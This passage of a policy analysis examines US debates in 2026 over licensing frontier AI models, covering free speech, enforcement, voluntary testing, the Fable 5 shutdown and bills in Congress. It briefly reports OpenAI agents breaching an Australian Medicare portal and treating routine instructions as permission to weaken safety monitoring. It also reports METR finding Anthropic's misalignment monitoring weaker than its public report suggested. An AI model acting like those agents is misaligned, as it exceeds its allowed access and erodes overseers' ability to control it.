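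MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the government should oversee the development process itself. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or the data centres that host them. Toner's objection is a good reason to reject pre-approval, but it only partly helps libertarians because it can also support a licence to train, which reaches further into a company's work.

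### Approval and the First Amendment

A language model produces text, so requiring official permission for one resembles the old licensing of printing presses. American law has a strong presumption against prior restraint, which is when the government blocks speech before it occurs. Thierer and Chilson wrote in 2023 that if "code is speech", then algorithms are speech too. Thierer was more cautious in the 2026 newsletter, saying that officials could probably regulate some aspects of a model's safety without affecting speech, but that regulation might affect it at some point.

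Mark and Scher (2025), who support approval rules, examine the case law in *Governing AI R&D*. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write and discuss them. Their main precedent is Bernstein's challenge to a federal licensing rule that kept him from publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed that his software was speech. An appeals court later declined to extend that finding to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine. Mark and Scher put model weights in the same category as object code, since nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn another person's ideas. This distinction helps the government because a rule on release mainly controls the weights.

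People use models to express themselves, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as the user's speech. They add that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. They conclude that pre-approval would probably count as an administrative prior restraint. Courts allow such restraints if the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court and the government must justify a refusal.

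The legal standard would also depend on what the tests measure. If a test concerns what a model may output on some subject, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages to do. A test for instructions on making biological weapons might face this standard. Mark and Scher think it could survive, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for groups on its terrorist list. A test of conduct, such as whether a model seeks power or schemes against its operators, might face a less demanding standard, although conduct is hard to separate from speech in a system that acts by producing text.

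If this analysis is right, Congress could license frontier models but would have to draft the law carefully. Hassett's standard, that a model be "proven safe", would be hard to defend because it does not specify what a developer must prove. Mark and Scher also believe a licensing agency would need new authority from Congress, so an executive order would not be enough. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech, and a ruling could prove any of these forecasts wrong.

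Cato's writers are at least as concerned about pressure that never reaches a court. Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, argues that barriers to entry would leave people with fewer models and so fewer points of view. He expects competition to protect expression if new companies can enter, because users can change chatbots in a few clicks, whereas leaving a social network means losing an audience. He also fears that officials will press their own ideas of misinformation and hate speech on developers. His most prominent example of a restrictive model is Google's Gemini, which refused almost all requests for images of white people. Google made that choice without a licensing agency, but its users could switch to another model.

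In May 2026 Cato called pre-approval a potential "kill switch" over speech and innovation, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026). That July the Cato Institute (2026) predicted that an FDA for AI would punish companies that were out of political favour. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA gains such leverage over drug companies, though they treat it as a reason for companies to follow the rules. A drug company's profits depend on future approvals, so it has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have the same reasons, and officials could exploit that dependence without refusing a licence.

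The safeguards that Mark and Scher list offer little protection against this, because a developer that gives in has no license refusal to appeal. Other people may not be able to sue either. Inserra notes that the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the users and states who brought it lacked standing.

The White House has made the speech argument itself. When President Trump signed an order on voluntary testing in June 2026, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (560 The Answer, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). Within weeks the administration had revoked public access to an Anthropic model over security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). *We're Setting Guardrails on AI,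 but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Third Way draws a different lesson because it believes the government can already veto releases. A statute with published tests and firm deadlines might leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

### Enforcement across borders

An American licence would not bind foreign developers, including the Chinese companies that opponents of licensing most fear. Some supporters of strict controls therefore want international agreements. In a 2023 R Street study of existential risk and global governance, Thierer argued that worldwide licensing would require intrusive surveillance of computing and that states might break the rules anyway. The more a government could gain from secretly training a forbidden model, the more closely inspectors would have to watch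 everyone's computers.

Guha and colleagues expect evasion abroad for similar reasons. Governments control hardware exports because they have found it so hard to stop software from crossing borders. Companies may also alter their products so that the rules don't cover them.

Supporters of controls reply that inspectors would not have to watch everyone. Carpenter and Ezell point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power, money and electricity that it happens in large data centres. The companies that supply the computing power could notice a big training run even if the developer did not disclose it. Inspection would then be more like supervising a few heavy industries than surveilling ordinary computer users.

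This is a good answer as long as dangerous models need enormous training runs. It does not cover models that people have already copied, because modifying a model takes far less computing than training it. Wheeler compares copied models with pirate radio. While he was at the FCC, the agency shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. Regulators would also have to watch more and smaller sites as training became more efficient. Thierer's fear of surveillance is therefore more convincing when applied to a permanent effort to keep certain abilities out of everyone's hands than to a rule about the largest training runs.

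Inspectors also need a government's permission to enter, and a government could refuse or run its own secret programme. Carpenter and Ezell accept that laboratories might move to countries with weaker rules, but they see some reason for hope in drug regulation. Europe long had looser standards than the United States, but it tightened them rather than causing American standards to fall. The comparison is limited because strict drug rules protect a country's patients whatever its neighbours do, whereas a country that restricts its AI may fear giving a rival a military advantage.

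*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, which would address Toner's objection. People who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison. Abroad, the United States would use agreements and export controls to try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

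In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the bill an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. They think its foreign policy could mean restrictions on countries that stay outside the agreements. They also find the bill inconsistent with Sanders's earlier plan to fund public programmes from AI companies' returns, since a pause would shrink those returns.

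The bill's definition of superintelligence also gives critics grounds to object. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Astra does qualify, the ban could cover a product already in use.

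Much of R Street's criticism, however, concerns the pause, the prison terms and the ban, which a narrower licensing law would not need. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Thierer and Thielman still take it seriously because they see policymakers and the press openly discussing many of Sanders's ideas.

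## What they would do instead, and how 2026 tested it

Opponents of licensing would govern AI mainly through existing laws. They would add voluntary testing of the most capable models and a federal bar on most state rules for AI development. Thierer and others had set out this programme by 2025, but the government's actions in the summer of 2026 led several of them to ask Congress for more.

### Existing laws and agencies

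The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau clarified that this applies even when a lender uses a complicated algorithm to decide who gets credit. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company whose chatbot deceives customers. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, also relies on civil rights law, product recalls and private lawsuits. This after-the-fact enforcement gives developers a reason to be careful, because they could face penalties.

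The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economics to legal questions, supports this approach but complains that many existing rules assume a human operator. In January 2018 General Motors asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to exempt a self-driving car from some of those rules. The agency took 15 months to invite public comment, and it still hadn't made a decision when the company withdrew its request in 2020. ICLE wants agencies to test performance instead, for example whether a car stays in its lane, and to use waivers and trial programmes more often.

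This system still includes many licences, since a new medical device may need approval whether or not it uses AI. ICLE wants to reform such rules while keeping their safety requirements, but it objects to new rules specifically for AI.

### The learning period

State legislatures were already writing such rules. Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills across the country in the first three months of 2025. He asked Congress to preempt state laws that interfere with the national market. If members could not agree on how to do that, he asked them to declare a "learning period moratorium", which would stop Congress and the states from adopting certain new AI rules for a limited time but leave existing law in force. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating frontier models, as California's legislature had tried to do in 2024 with a bill the governor vetoed.

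After a moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress in the summer of 2025, Thierer testified that September at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. He suggested that CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), oversee the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority if Congress chose, while states used their general laws against harmful uses. He was also open to "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability.

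ICLE gives the economic argument for waiting, which it calls "strategic forbearance". A rule is hard to undo once companies have paid to comply with it, but a government that waits can still adopt the rule later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm if a suspected risk is real, and there is a 30% chance that it is. Adopting the rule now yields an average gain of $2 billion (30% of $40 billion, minus the $10 billion cost). If the government can find out within a year whether the risk is real, and adopts the rule only if it is, the average gain rises to $9 billion (30% of the $30 billion left after the cost). But this assumes no harm occurs during the year. If more than about $23 billion of the $40 billion would occur before the rule took effect, adopting it now is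 better.

The argument for waiting is therefore strong when harms are gradual and visible, as with biased hiring software, but weak when most of the damage could come at once or when waiting teaches officials little.

ICLE and Thierer both cite commercial spaceflight as a precedent. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing certain safety rules for private human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred, and required companies to warn passengers of the risks and get their written consent. ICLE credits the law with helping a new industry grow, but acknowledges that the agency kept its power to license launches and protect the general public. Licensing therefore still protected people on the ground, and victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would be more like them than like passengers who had accepted the danger.

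### Voluntary testing and its limits

For frontier models, critics of licensing prefer voluntary testing. Londoño describes how it works in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). NIST publishes guidelines that companies may follow, and most frontier developers have signed up for CAISI's tests. He calls CAISI an "early alert system" that gives the government and the public some independent check on companies' safety claims.

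Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the main objection, which is that a reckless company can stay out of a voluntary scheme and a cooperative one can leave later. Liability is also limited, because a court can order compensation but cannot undo mass deaths. A company can pay no more than it owns, so a developer worth $1 billion has as much money at stake in a $1 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one.

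Two sets of disclosures in late 2026 bear on this objection. In October the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

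Supporters of voluntary oversight can point out that METR reached and published these criticisms without a licensing law. But the review also suggests that public reports are not enough without an auditor who can see what a company leaves out, and METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. The review isn't a good argument for licensing either, because if the available methods might miss a dangerous model, an agency using them might approve one.

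By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of the agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

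The three-month silence over the Medicare breach is good evidence for a legal duty to report incidents promptly. It is weaker evidence for pre-approval, which does not address agents a company runs before release, as in the cyberattacks MacCarthy and Beier describe. The incidents also show that developers do not fully control their agents, though none of the harm OpenAI has reported was catastrophic.

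### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration had favoured voluntary cooperation until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April 2026. On 6 May Hassett said the White House was studying an order to vet new models "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported.

The order officials drafted was much milder. Under the text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called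 to warn him that voluntary review could turn into de facto licensing, meaning that companies could not safely refuse it.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought this was a mistake. They accepted that a 90-day review had real drawbacks and doubted that CAISI had the staff for it, since Chilson had pointed out that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. But they argued that if opponents blocked even this process, the White House would have no orderly way to respond to an AI-driven cyberattack and would improvise harsher rules under political pressure.

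Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cuts the review period from 90 days to 30. Chilson and Thierer put a model's time on the market at 10 to 15 months, so 30 days is 7% to 10% of it. The review period still ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, which may be some time before the public can use it. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, and the order sets no deadline for each decision.

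The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The leaked draft had the same wording, although Just Security treated the clause as an addition to the final version. The clause provides only that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws.

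In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout welcomed the decision not to require a "federal permission slip" but warned that a review based on secret tests could "grow teeth later".

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable was for general use, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

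In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably relied on a 2018 export-control law. Under its regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and officials can immediately impose a licence requirement on a company by letter. The department had used such letters to limit chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this one unprecedented in breadth. Rozenshtein also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

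The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding minor and said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier releases. It added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

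On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes new safeguards that also block a larger number of harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with the tests and computing power for research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) saw the promises partly as an attempt to avoid another forced withdrawal.

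While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed on 26 June, but said this was not how it preferred to release models. It released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, after CAISI had tested the model further and officials had met the company. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted."

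The official was formally right about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had agreed to a request. But Anthropic had just refused a request to withdraw Fable, and the government had responded with a compulsory licence, so OpenAI could hardly assume it was free to refuse. The GPT-5.6 delay can therefore be called de facto licensing, while the Fable letter imposed an actual licence requirement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also concluded that the administration's actions amounted to a de facto licensing regime.

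Both warnings from May proved partly right. Sacks had feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and within weeks companies were waiting for official consent. But the Fable letter most likely rested on a 2018 law, so blocking the June order would not have prevented it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted improvised controls if there was no settled process. Trump signed the order, but it gave agencies 60 days to design the review, so no process was in place when the letter went out on the tenth day.

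### How opponents responded

Chilson and Thierer responded within days in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026). They compared the letter to the FDA suddenly ordering everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why, and expected companies to hold back new models if officials could withdraw one at any time for undisclosed reasons. They also suspected that Anthropic might eventually benefit, since it favoured a legal power to block dangerous models and the government had now set a precedent for one. Even so, they called on Congress to pass "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilian officials in charge.

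Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argued that this approach might be worse than FDA-style approval, which he still considers a bad way to govern AI. An agency created by Congress must give reasons tied to specific risks and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over unpublished standards. He called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and asked Congress to define what the executive may do to a model it considers dangerous.

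Londoño also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case suggests that taking part may not protect them either, because Anthropic cooperated with testing before launch and still lost its model when officials changed their minds.

The summer's delays were shorter than the order's 30-day review. Fable was offline for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13. The case against informal control therefore depends less on lost time than on unpredictability, which a licensing statute with published tests and deadlines might reduce. Londoño's comparison helps supporters of such a statute, although he draws a different conclusion. Secrecy remained a problem after the models returned. In August, after reports that the White House would not publish its testing framework, Londoño asked in a Cato Institute news release (2026) whether a developer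 that made a false safety claim would still be liable if the government had approved its model.

### The bills of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first legislation to offer opponents of licensing what they had asked for. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with every new model. Private auditors with full access to the company's records would check these documents twice a year. CAISI would get $100 million a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft would require developers to report serious safety incidents and would protect whistleblowers. The draft would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

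The Cato Institute found that the draft seemed to balance safety against the dangers of pre-release vetting. A company would still decide when to release a model, but officials could use its reports to establish fault if something went wrong. Cato also argued that light regulation could help innovation by replacing unpredictable decisions like the Fable shutdown. Notably for a libertarian institute, Cato accepts that a modest federal rule can leave companies freer than no rule at all.

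Cato had reservations too. The auditors would need a federal licence, which could lead to regulatory capture, and they would be immune from most lawsuits over the models they audit. The draft might also oblige developers to give some open-source programmers free access to their models. Cato's greatest concern was that most of the system would expire after three years, whereas ICLE wants every future AI regulation to have an expiry date.

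Opponents of licensing now broadly support a permanent, well-funded CAISI, and some also accept mandatory transparency. They disagree about how much else Congress should require before there is evidence of harm. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, agrees that Congress is the right body to act but wants lawmakers to look first to existing law and then respond narrowly to particular uses. ICLE prefers to gather evidence before imposing detailed duties, and Lyons doubts that officials can certify a model's safety at all. Chilson and Thierer want clear federal standards but leave open what should happen to a model that fails to meet them, while Anthropic would let the government block it.

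Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will also require a bipartisan compromise. That may be hard to reach. Bullock (2026), for example, in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but thinks its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

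By December the main proposals in Congress had moved towards licensing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, which is the pre-approval that Thierer and Chilson have opposed since 2023. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but it would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. That provision is close to the tailored liability Thierer said he might accept. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so opponents of licensing would face a federal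 veto over new models without getting the preemption they have sought since 2025.
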